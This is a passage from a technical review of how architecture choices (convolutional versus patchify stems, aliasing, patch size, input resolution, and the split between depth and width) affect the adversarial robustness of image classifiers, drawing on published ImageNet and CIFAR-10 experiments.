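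The best support comes from ResNet-50. Croce and Hein trained each version of the network on clean images with the same short schedule before training it adversarially, so neither stem started with borrowed weights. This is what changed when a patchify stem replaced the original one:

| Activation in the network | Clean accuracy, standard training | ℓ∞ accuracy, adversarial training | ℓ2 accuracy, adversarial training |
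|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | +1.1 | −0.7 | +18.7 |
| GELU | +0.1 | +3.8 | +24.0 |

With 1,000 test images, neither change in clean accuracy is distinguishable from noise. The changes in ℓ2 robust accuracy are far too large to be noise, and nobody could have predicted them from the clean results. The comparison has to set clean accuracy against robust accuracy because standard training leaves almost no robust accuracy for a stem to change.

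### How far a perturbation can move one filter

The stem is the only part of the network that sees the perturbation directly, so it's natural to ask how much of the perturbation its filters let through. A filter with weights w turns the pixel values x under its window into the number w·x. A perturbation δ changes that number by w·δ, and the largest possible change depends on the threat model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_2,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$$

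To increase a filter's output the most, an ℓ∞ attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker moves each value in proportion to its weight, and an ℓ1 attacker changes only the value with the largest absolute weight.

A 16×16 filter covering three colour channels has 768 weights, and a 3×3 filter has 27. If each filter has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and its weights are all the same size, each weight is 0.036 in the large filter and 0.192 in the small one.

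| Threat model | 16×16×3 filter | 3×3×3 filter |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 27.7ε | 5.2ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | ε |
| ℓ1 | 0.036ε | 0.192ε |

At ε = 4/255, the ℓ∞ attacker can move the large filter's output by 0.43 and the small one's by 0.08. This difference is not a good explanation for the advantage of small first kernels, because the table's other rows don't match the experiments. According to the table, a small filter should help under ℓ∞, make no difference under ℓ2 and hurt under ℓ1. But ViT-S gained about 4 points under ℓ∞ from its convolutional stem, 13 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1.

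The ℓ1 entries also don't account for the limits on brightness. The usual radius is 75, and no value can change by more than 1, so an attacker using the full radius has to change at least 75 values. That moves the large filter's output by at most 2.7 and the small filter's by at most 5.2, so the small filter is still more vulnerable.

The bound also fails for a more basic reason, which is that it measures the perturbation but not the signal. If all the weights are positive, a flat grey area of brightness 0.5 gives an output of 13.9 from the large filter and 2.6 from the small one. The perturbation can change both outputs by 3.1%, so the small filter's advantage disappears.

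The bound also covers only one layer, while the convolutional stem for ViT-S has four, whose filters have 27, 432, 864 and 1,728 weights. If each filter has uniform weights and an ℓ2 norm of 1, and we ignore the activation and normalisation layers, multiplying the four bounds gives about 132,000ε, compared with 27.7ε for the patchify stem. Worst-case bounds alone would therefore strongly favour the patchify stem. But no real stem comes near 132,000ε, because one perturbation can't be the worst case for every filter at once.

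Perturbations may do the most damage in very fine patterns, because natural images have little contrast between neighbouring pixels, while an attacker can use the full ε there. A filter that responds to such patterns therefore passes on a lot of perturbation and little of the image.

### Aliasing from large strides

Fine patterns are also the ones that downsampling distorts. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +4 and −4 (in units of 1/255) along a row of pixels. If a layer keeps only every second position, the remaining values can all be +4, which is the same as a uniform brightening. This is called aliasing. Blurring first with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ prevents it in this example, because each position becomes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 or −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. In general, a grid with stride s can represent only patterns that repeat every 2s pixels or more, which is 4 pixels for a stride of 2, 8 for ConvNeXt-T's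 patchify stem and 32 for ViT-S's. A patchify stem has to remove all finer patterns with the same single filter that extracts the features, while a stack of layers with small strides can filter them out over several steps.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, measured aliasing in each downsampling convolution. They compared its usual output with the output computed at full resolution and stripped of high frequencies before downsampling. Their measure is the average difference between the two, which is zero if there is no aliasing. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had significantly less aliasing than ordinary ones with the same architecture, and aliasing rose when robust overfitting began during training. This is a correlation, though, and the layers they measured were in the later blocks of the network, not in the stem.

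*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) replaces each downsampling step with one that takes the Fourier transform of the grid, keeps only the frequencies that the smaller grid can represent, and transforms back. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training, this raised accuracy under a PGD attack at 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%. With one-step adversarial training at 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.0% to 36.7%.

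Here the first layers do matter more in adversarial training, but the effect comes from preventing catastrophic overfitting, which a random start also does without extra computation. Against a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts, the alias-free network reached 38.4% accuracy, below the 44% to 46% that Wong and colleagues got with a random start. Blurring filters that reduce aliasing without removing it did not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

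On ImageNet, the gain in robust accuracy nearly disappeared. A ResNet-50 with alias-free downsampling and one-step training reached 27.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 26.2% for Wong and colleagues' network. Its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher, but the two networks used different training recipes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, report a pattern closer to that of the convolutional stem. They changed common layers to reduce aliasing and combined these changes with robust training. The combination did better than robust training alone under ℓ2 attacks and little or no worse under ℓ∞ attacks. Because the changes apply to many kinds of layer, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the stem.

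Aliasing doesn't explain the results of Singh and colleagues' search over ViT-S stems as easily. Stems that started with a stride of 4 were as robust to ℓ2 attacks as the stem that started with a stride of 2, and more robust to ℓ1 attacks. If aliasing in the first layer were the main problem, the stem that started with a stride of 2 should have been more robust.

### What robust networks learn in their first layer

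In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared the 3×3 filters from 71 publicly available models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with filters from the same architectures after ordinary training. The largest differences were in the deepest layers and the first convolution. In robust models, the first layer consistently learned filters that can remove part of the perturbation, whatever the architecture.

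This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training gives the first layer an extra function. But it covers only 3×3 filters, which excludes the 7×7 first layer of ResNet-50 and every patchify stem discussed here. The deepest layers also changed just as conspicuously, so the first layer isn't unique.

The filter bound suggests one way a layer could remove perturbations. Consider a 3×3 filter with an ℓ2 norm of 1 whose weights sum to zero, so its output on any flat area is 0. An ℓ∞ attacker at 4/255 can raise that output to at most 0.08. If the layer subtracts 0.08 and then applies a ReLU, it removes every permitted perturbation of a flat area, but it also removes real patterns with equally faint contrast.

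A patchify stem in a ViT can't do this because no activation function follows it, whereas a convolutional stem has one after every layer. But an activation function alone is evidently not enough. When Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-T a single 7×7 layer with a stride of 4 followed by a GELU, the model was no more robust to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks than it was with a patchify stem.

### Does a patchify stem throw away too much detail?

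Peng and colleagues credit the convolutional stem's advantage to overlapping windows and "less aggressive" downsampling. The advantage doesn't seem to come from keeping fine detail that a patchify stem discards. ConvNeXt-T's patchify stem turns each tile of 48 pixel values into 96 channels, so it need not lose any information, yet replacing it with a convolutional stem raised ℓ2 accuracy by about 10 points in the 300-epoch runs. ViT-S's patchify stem turns 768 values into 384, so it does have to discard at least half of the dimensions of each tile, but the convolutional stem also ends with 384 channels at each of the same 196 positions.

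If there is a difference, it must lie in which details survive. The convolutional stem's first layer produces a 112×112 grid with 48 channels, about four times as many numbers as the picture contains, and later layers use their activation functions to help select what to keep. A patchify stem makes this selection in one linear step. This explanation fits the evidence that wider stems are more robust, but no experiment isolates the effect.

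### Stability of training

The explanation with the most evidence in standard training is that a patchify stem makes a transformer hard to optimise. In the first of several tests, Xiao and colleagues compared AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). After 50 epochs of training, accuracy was lower with SGD than with AdamW by 5.3 points for the network with a patchify stem and by 0.7 points for the one with a convolutional stem.

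They also trained each network 64 times with random learning rates and weight decays. Among their 18-billion-FLOP networks trained with SGD, about 60% of the runs with a convolutional stem came within 4 points of the best one. Fewer than 20% of the patchify runs did, and most patchify runs failed to converge.

The large patch itself seems to cause part of the problem. Xiao and colleagues built stems with three 3×3 convolutions followed by one patchify layer, keeping the FLOPs roughly matched. After 50 epochs, accuracy was 75.7% with patches of 2 or 4 pixels in that layer, 74.9% with 8 pixels and 73.8% with 16. The fully convolutional stem reached 76.0% and the plain patchify stem 72.3%.

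*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) also finds that convolutional stems stabilise training and make the tokens more diverse, but it attributes these benefits to the stem's ReLU structure. Xiao and colleagues, however, found that adding batch normalisation and a ReLU after the patchify layer changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Both findings can be right if the activation functions help only between convolutions.

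Adversarial training is a harder optimisation problem than standard training, so Singh and colleagues tried the convolutional stem for it. Adversarial training can fail outright on ImageNet, as it did when they trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation.

If difficulty were the whole story, though, the stem's advantage should shrink as better initial weights and longer schedules make training easier. For ViT-S, it did not shrink consistently:

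| Recipe | Gain under ℓ∞ | Gain under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| + initial weights from clean training | 5.2 | 12.6 |
| + heavy augmentation | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| + 300 epochs in place of 50 | 4.1 | 12.9 |

Easier training probably explains part of the ℓ∞ gain, since *MIMIR*'s adversarial pre-training cut that gain to about 2 points. Other results don't fit this explanation. The ℓ∞ gain fell by only 0.7 points when training was six times longer, which is within sampling noise, and it doubled with better initial weights. The ℓ2 gain was largest in the longest runs, where it should have been smallest if easier training were the cause.

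### The gain under ℓ2 and ℓ1

Singh and colleagues list this gain as an open question. Croce and Hein had made a conjecture about a related effect, the higher ℓ2 accuracy of ResNet-50 with a patchify stem. Any perturbation with d values satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

so the smaller d is, the more an ℓ∞ limit says about ℓ2 size. For a whole picture, √d is 388. For a 4×4 tile with three colour channels, it is 6.9. Croce and Hein suggest that a patchify stem works on small separate groups of pixels, which makes the two threat models more alike, so that training against one carries over to the other.

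The evidence doesn't support this conjecture. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can put the whole perturbation into one 4×4 tile and change each value by 74/255, about 18 times the limit used in training. The conjecture also implies that smaller tiles should help, but ConvNeXt-T with 4×4 tiles and ViT-S with 16×16 tiles have almost the same ℓ2 accuracy. Convolutional stems, whose windows overlap and so don't separate the pixels into groups, do better than both.

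Another possibility is that a convolutional stem limits the damage from concentrated changes. An ℓ1 attacker can raise 75 values in a single 16×16 tile from black to full brightness. In a patchify stem, all of those changes feed directly into the tile's token. In the convolutional stem for ViT-S, a pixel reaches at most four positions of the first grid, and layer normalisation rescales each position before the next layer, so the effect can't grow in proportion to the change. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel a little, so this would help much less.

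That would explain why the gains are larger under ℓ2 and ℓ1, but the same result counts against it. ConvNeXt-T's patchify stem also normalises its output, and it divides the image into 3,136 small tiles, so it should contain damage better than ViT-S's stem, which uses 196 large ones. Yet the two networks have almost the same ℓ1 accuracy.

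## How do patch size, token count and input resolution affect robustness?

A moderately higher input resolution raises robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, typically by 1 to 2 points, even though it gives the attacker more values to change. Smaller patches give a vision transformer more tokens and therefore more computation, but their effect on robustness is much less certain, because the main ImageNet studies of adversarial training don't vary patch size while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

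### Tokens and the cost of attention

If a ViT cuts an image of R × R pixels into patches of P × P pixels, the number of tokens is

$$N = (R/P)^2$$

Each block does two kinds of work on these tokens. Some layers process every token separately, so their cost grows in proportion to N. Self-attention also works on every pair of tokens, at a cost that grows with N². For a network with D channels and the usual fourfold widening in the feed-forward part, one block takes about

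$$12ND^2 + 2N^2D$$

FLOPs, where the second term is the work on pairs. The table applies this to ViT-S, which has 12 blocks and 384 channels.

| Resolution / patch size | Tokens | Token pairs | FLOPs (billion) | Share spent on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 / 14 | 36 | 1,296 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 112 / 16 | 49 | 2,401 | 1.1 | 2% |
| 224 / 16 | 196 | 38,416 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 224 / 14 | 256 | 65,536 | 6.0 | 10% |
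| 336 / 14 | 576 | 331,776 | 15.3 | 20% |
| 224 / 8 | 784 | 614,656 | 22.3 | 25% |

The formula gives 4.5 billion operations for the standard ViT-S, compared with the 4.6 billion that Singh and colleagues report, because it leaves out the stem and the classifier. Halving the patch size from 16 to 8 quadruples the number of tokens, which multiplies the computation on pairs of tokens by 16 and the network's total computation by about five. With few tokens, total computation is nearly proportional to the number of tokens, N, because most of it happens within single tokens.

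Patch size barely affects a ViT's parameter count. Reducing the patch size of ViT-S from 16 to 8 pixels cuts the weights in its stem from 294,912 to 73,728 and raises the number of position-embedding parameters from 75,264 to 301,056. The total grows by about 4,600, in a network of 22 million parameters. Two ViTs can therefore have almost the same number of parameters while one takes five times as much computation as the other.

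### Why patch size is hard to isolate

If a ViT-S with 8-pixel patches were more robust than one with 16-pixel patches, the gain could come from the smaller patches, the larger number of tokens or the extra computation. Cancelling the extra computation would mean keeping only two or three of the 12 blocks, or about 145 of the 384 channels, which would make it a very different network. Halving the resolution along with the patch size would keep the token count at 196, but it would leave both the network and the attacker with a quarter of the pixels.

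A more useful control is a larger network that has 16-pixel patches and needs a similar amount of computation. After 50 epochs of Singh and colleagues' adversarial training, ViT-S scored 39.2% under AutoAttack, and ViT-B, which needs 17.6 billion FLOPs, scored 50.0%. A ViT-S with 8-pixel patches would need 22.3 billion FLOPs, so it would have to score about 11 points higher than the 16-pixel ViT-S before smaller patches looked like a better use of computation than a wider network.

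Singh and colleagues chose clean weights with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel inputs for every ViT, although public weights exist for other patch sizes and resolutions. They could have tested smaller patches, since a 50-epoch run with 8-pixel patches would have taken about as much compute as 250 epochs of the standard ViT-S, which is less than the 300-epoch runs they did carry out. Their convolutional stem gave ViT-S a gain of about 4 points without changing the token count.

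Other ImageNet studies leave the same gap:

- Croce and Hein compared types of stem, and the transformers they tested cut 224-pixel images into 16-pixel tiles.
- Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained and tested a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches at 224 pixels.
- The ImageNet results of Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, include a ViT-S at 37.9% and an XCiT-S12, a transformer with some convolutions, at 41.8%. Both use 16-pixel tiles, so the gap can't come from patch size.
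- *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks, two losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six datasets. Its design choices include the type and size of the network and the kind of pre-training, but not the patch size.

Some comparisons involve models with different patch sizes, but the models also differ in many other ways. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a ViT-B and a Swin-B for 10 epochs with five attack steps. Swin is a transformer that usually starts from 4×4-pixel patches and limits attention to windows of 7×7 tokens, which reduces the computation needed to handle so many tokens. With ordinary adversarial training, Swin-B reached 37.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and ViT-B reached 28.8%. With the paper's proposed training method, the scores were 38.6% and 34.6%. The gap fell from 9.1 to 4.0 points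 with no change in patch size, so it is weak evidence about the effect of patch size.

The most prominent results with 14-pixel patches are in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Trained on ImageNet alone, its ViT-H with 14-pixel patches scored 54.9% under PGD-20, and its ViT-L with 16-pixel patches scored 54.7%. The ViT-H also had about twice as many parameters, took 3.4 times the training compute and used two attack steps instead of one in the main phase of training. Smaller patches didn't produce a large gain here, but these other differences could mask a small benefit or loss.

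When Wang and colleagues added ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, and trained for longer, ViT-H led ViT-L by 60.5% to 58.3%. ViT-H had fewer tokens than ViT-L during most of that training, 36 against 49, because they shrank its images to 84 pixels. They attribute its larger lead to the extra data, which a larger network can use better, and nothing in the results suggests that patch size was the cause.

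### Is the token grid itself a weak point?

Croce and Hein tested whether an attacker can exploit the division of an image into patches. Their attack can change the pixels in one 16×16 square by any amount. If the square lines up with the grid, it replaces one token's entire patch. If it is centred on a corner of the grid, it covers a quarter of each of four patches.

For a ViT-S trained only on clean images, squares aligned with the token grid raised the loss much more than unaligned ones, although both reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations removed most of this difference. The robust ViT-S kept 24.7% accuracy against aligned squares and 22.5% against unaligned ones. A robust ResNet-50, which has no token grid, kept 15.3% and 17.4% for the same two sets of positions. These gaps of about two points are in opposite directions and are probably noise, since the test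 used only 1,000 images.

The position of the tiles therefore doesn't seem to matter much in an adversarially trained network. The ViTs in this experiment all used 16-pixel tiles, so we can't tell from it whether tile size matters.

### Equal token counts, different results

To reduce the computation needed for training, Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens while keeping the patch size at 16. They trained a ViT-B on ImageNet for 200 epochs with a one-step attack, and reduced the token count by shrinking the whole image, dropping random patches, or keeping only one large block of neighbouring patches. They then fine-tuned every network for 20 epochs on full 224-pixel images with a three-step attack.

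| Input in the main phase | Tokens | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full picture, 224 pixels | 196 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| shrunk to 160 pixels | 100 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| one block, half of the tiles | 98 | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| random half of the tiles | 98 | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| shrunk to 112 pixels | 49 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| one block, a quarter of the tiles | 49 | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
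| random quarter of the tiles | 49 | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| shrunk to 96 pixels | 36 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

With 49 tokens, robust accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 52.5%, although the three networks had the same patch size, trainable weights and computation. The content of the tokens evidently matters at least as much as their number. Shrinking the picture, which loses detail but keeps every part of it, worked best at every token count. The network given 36 tokens from a shrunk picture was more robust than both networks given 49 tokens from a partly hidden one.

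The shrunk images also provide the closest test here of coarser patches. When an image is reduced from 224 to 112 pixels, each 16-pixel patch covers as much of the scene as a 32-pixel patch would in the original. Training on images reduced to 112 pixels lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, and training on images reduced to 160 pixels lowered it by 0.6 points.

Fine-tuning probably hides some of the robustness lost by training at lower resolution. Without it, robust accuracy was 43.2% for the network trained at 160 pixels and 39.3% for the one trained at 112 pixels, a gap of 3.9 points that fine-tuning narrowed to 1.4. Fine-tuning the 112-pixel network for 20 epochs at full resolution with the same one-step attack raised its robust accuracy to 50.6%, and using three attack steps in those epochs added another 1.9 points. Using the same computation for more epochs at 112 pixels gave much worse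 results, so the higher resolution seems to account for most of the gain.

Wang and colleagues couldn't train Swin effectively on 112-pixel images without changing its architecture. Swin halves its grid three times after the stem, so a 112-pixel image leaves only a 3×3 grid in the last stage, smaller than the 7×7 window in which Swin computes attention.

### What a fixed radius allows at a higher resolution

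A 224-pixel image has 150,528 values and a 380-pixel image has 433,200. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an attacker can change every value by up to 4/255, which is a reason to expect higher resolution to make a network easier to fool. Xie and colleagues describe this as the general belief before their experiments.

A linear classifier shows how much the attacker gains. Suppose it computes the score w·x from a 224-pixel picture x. Now double the resolution by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of copies, and let a new classifier average each block before applying the same weights. Its score for the clean picture is unchanged. Each original weight w has become four weights of w/4, and the largest change an attacker can make to the score is

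| Threat model | At 224 pixels | At 448 pixels, same radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε‖w‖₁ | ε‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₂ | ½ ε‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | ε‖w‖∞ | ¼ ε‖w‖∞ |

When an image is enlarged by repeating each pixel as a block, an ℓ∞ attacker can still use any perturbation of the small image by copying each change across its block. The attacker can also add patterns finer than the old pixels, but these help only if the network responds to fine detail, which is also the reason to raise the resolution. Whether robust accuracy rises or falls depends on whether the network gains more from the fine detail than the attacker does. ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers become weaker if their radius stays the same.

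### Training and testing at a higher resolution

Xie and colleagues raised the training and test resolution for ResNet-50 with SiLU, using the same training and test attacks as in their other experiments.

| Input resolution | Relative FLOPs | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.0 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| 299 | 1.8 | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| 380 | 2.9 | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Robust accuracy rose with input resolution, contrary to common belief, but the gains shrank sharply. The first increase added 1.5 points and the second only 0.3, which is too small to trust from single runs. The ReLU version gained 3.9 points between 224 and 380 pixels, roughly twice as much as the SiLU version, though it started from a much lower score.

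Higher resolution also took a lot of compute for the robustness it added. The FLOPs of a convolutional network grow with the number of pixels, so ResNet-50 needs about 7.3 billion at 299 pixels. ResNet-101, a deeper network, needs 7.9 billion at 224 pixels, and in the same experiments it gained 3.2 points over ResNet-50, about twice as much as the higher resolution did.

Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain. Larger images may allow stronger adversarial examples in training, which should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. They may also increase the network's capacity to learn good representations, which should raise both. Clean accuracy rose at each step, so stronger training examples can't be the whole explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Xie and colleagues also trained and tested each network at the same resolution, so their results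 don't show how much of the gain came from training on larger images and how much from testing on them.

### Testing a 224-pixel network on larger pictures

Singh and colleagues took networks trained only on 224-pixel images and tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384. They scaled the resizing and cropping in proportion, so the network saw the same part of the scene at every resolution. For a 256-pixel test, for example, they resized the image to about 293 pixels and cropped the central 256. Convolutional networks accept other input sizes without modification. For the ViTs, they interpolated the position embeddings, the learned numbers that encode each token's location.

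All eight networks tested were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The best resolution for each was chosen with a shortened attack, and robust accuracy at that resolution was measured with AutoAttack at 4/255. The gains over 224 pixels ranged from 0.2 points for ViT-S with a patchify stem to 2.2 points for the isotropic ConvNeXts. ViT-S with a convolutional stem gained 1.2 points at 288 pixels, where it has 324 tokens. Choosing the best resolution after seeing the results slightly inflates these gains, but an increase in all eight networks is unlikely to be luck.

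They studied one network, ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, at five radii. Except in the first row, the figures below are its accuracies under AutoAttack.

| ℓ∞ radius | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
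| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, the perturbation limit used in training, the network gained 1.2 points at 256 pixels. At 8/255, it gained 0.6 points at 256 pixels but lost 0.6 at 288 and 2.5 at 320.

Raising the input resolution from 224 to 320 pixels increased clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The attack at 2/255 lowered accuracy by 8.8 points at 320 pixels and 9.0 points at 224. The drops were 20.6 and 19.8 points at 4/255, and 49.3 and 45.5 points at 8/255. The larger input therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage at the smaller radii, but at 8/255 it increased the drop by nearly 4 points, which more than cancelled the gain in clean accuracy.

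The gain in clean accuracy is probably not specific to adversarial training, since standard ImageNet classifiers also tend to improve when test images are somewhat larger than training images. The usual explanation is that random training crops, resized to 224 pixels, show objects larger on average than the central crop used at test time. A larger test image corrects this mismatch by enlarging the objects. If this is the main cause here, the test-time gain is a different effect from the one Xie and colleagues found, because they also trained their networks at the higher resolution.

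The results at 192 pixels are consistent with this interpretation. The attacker has 27% fewer values to change at 192 pixels than at 224, but the network was less robust at every radius, by 3.1 points at 4/255.

### Fine-tuning at 336 pixels

Wang and colleagues raised the resolution in stages in their largest runs. They trained a ViT-H with 14-pixel patches on 5.12 billion samples, mostly web images, at 84 pixels, then on 38.4 million samples at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. The number of tokens per image rose from 36 to 256 to 576. The last stage added only about 3% to the training compute because it covered so few samples.

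The network scored 68.2% under PGD-20 before the 336-pixel stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack after it. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the true gain is probably larger than 1.6 points. But Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack results on the 5,000 RobustBench images and don't say whether PGD-20 used the same ones, so sampling could account for some of the difference. The 336-pixel stage also added training, and no control run used the same amount of compute at 224 pixels. The result is consistent with the other evidence that higher resolution helps at 4/255, but it doesn't show how much.

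### Rescaling the ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii

An ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each value separately, so the same radius allows the same change per value at every resolution. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 radius limits the combined change across the whole image. With an ℓ2 radius of 2, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value of a 224×224 image by about 1.3/255, but each value of a 336×336 image by only about 0.9/255.

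Singh and colleagues keep the average change per value constant. For a picture with d values, the average is ε₂/√d, so the ℓ2 radius has to grow with the square root of d, which means in proportion to the side of the picture:

$$\varepsilon_2(R) = 2\cdot\frac{R}{224}$$

The linear classifier gives the same rule, since doubling the image's side halved the effect of the ℓ2 attack. Doubling the side cut the effect of the ℓ1 attack to a quarter, so the ℓ1 radius should grow in proportion to the number of pixels, as 75 · (R/224)².

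| Resolution | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 1.71 | 55 |
| 224 | 2 | 75 |
| 256 | 2.29 | 98 |
| 288 | 2.57 | 124 |
| 320 | 2.86 | 153 |
| 336 | 3 | 169 |
| 384 | 3.43 | 220 |

This rule can strengthen attacks that change only a few values. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 2 can switch four values from black to full brightness, and one with a radius of 3 can switch nine. Nine values are the same share of a 336-pixel-wide image as four are of a 224-pixel-wide image, but in a ViT with a fixed patch size, all nine can fall within a single patch. Singh and colleagues accept that the rescaled attack may be somewhat stronger than the original, but prefer it to an attack that weakens as the image grows. With rescaled radii, they found that higher test resolution improved ℓ2 accuracy only marginally, although networks with convolutional stems kept their ℓ2 accuracy even on much larger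 images.

The choice of radius can change ℓ2 and ℓ1 results by more than most architectural changes do. Wang and colleagues compare robust networks in a table that gives a single ℓ2 radius of 2 and a single ℓ1 radius of 75 for all resolutions. It includes a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, trained by Singh and colleagues at 224 pixels and tested at two resolutions:

| Test resolution | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 2 | ℓ1 75 |
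|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| 320 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |

The ℓ∞ gain of 1.7 points is similar to the other networks' gains. The gains of 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 points under ℓ1 are far larger, but most of that improvement probably comes from a weaker attack. An ℓ2 radius of 2 at 320 pixels corresponds to only 1.4 at 224 pixels, and an ℓ1 radius of 75 corresponds to about 37.

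The same caution applies to the ViT-H that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned at 336 pixels, which scored 69.8% under ℓ2 and 46.0% under ℓ1. The attack radii correspond to about 1.33 and 33 at 224 pixels, so comparing it with any network tested at 224 pixels overstates its advantage under these norms. Comparing it with the 320-pixel ConvNeXt-L is nearly fair, because the attacks on the two networks are almost equally strong relative to image size.

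## How should a fixed budget be split between depth and width?

For ResNet-style networks with a fixed parameter count, adversarial training seems to work better with more blocks, fewer channels and a small last stage. On ImageNet, a change of this kind raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 3.3 points. But networks of that shape do more computation per parameter. Among existing networks with about the same computation, the deeper ones' lead over the wider ones ranges from almost nothing to almost 2 points.

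### What a block costs

A stage's depth D is its number of blocks, and its width W is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. In ResNet-50, a block receives and returns 4W channels. Its three convolutions have 4W², 9W² and 4W² weights, or 17W² in total. Each weight is applied at every position of an m×m grid, so the block takes 17W²m² FLOPs. A stage's weights and FLOPs are therefore proportional to D and to W², so halving the width allows four times as many blocks with the same weights and FLOPs.

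From one stage to the next, W doubles and m halves, so a block's weights quadruple and its FLOPs stay the same. The table gives the formula's results for ResNet-50, leaving out the stem, the classifier and the extra convolutions on the shortcuts.

| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Grid | Weights (million) | FLOPs (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 56×56 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 28×28 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
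| 3 | 6 | 256 | 14×14 | 6.7 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 7×7 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

The last stage has 63% of these weights and does 19% of the computation. Moving weights from the last stage to earlier ones keeps the parameter count the same but increases the FLOPs. Most of the experiments below compare networks with equal parameter counts or equal FLOPs, but not both.

### Shrinking the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from WideResNet-34-10, the usual large network for CIFAR-10. It has three stages of five blocks, and its widening factor of 10 gives the stages 160, 320 and 640 channels. They varied the number of blocks in each stage among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, trained all 125 combinations with a ten-step attack at 8/255, and tested every network with PGD-20.

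The standard network ranked 45th. The best one had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and 22 million parameters, about half as many parameters as the standard network. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and at around 20 million the choice of depths alone changed robust accuracy by about 6 points. The five best networks all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, and removing them from the last stage raised it.

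Reducing the width of the last stage worked about as well. With widening factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network reached roughly 54% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with about 52% for the standard network, and needed only 17 million parameters. Removing the last stage altogether, however, left the network 2 points below the standard one. Huang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of their best depths and best widths, and none beat simply narrowing the last stage.

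Doubling all the widths of the 10-10-4 network gives it 68 million parameters, close to the 66 million of a WideResNet-34-12. Under AutoAttack, the reshaped network was more accurate than the WideResNet with both ordinary adversarial training (50.0% to 49.2%) and TRADES (53.5% to 51.8%). However, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists 19.1 billion FLOPs for the reshaped network and 9.6 billion for the WideResNet-34-12. It also compares the reshaped network with a WideResNet-46-14, which is closer in computation at 18.6 billion FLOPs. There the reshaped network's lead under AutoAttack was only 0.6 points (53.2% to 52.6%), although it had about half the parameters.

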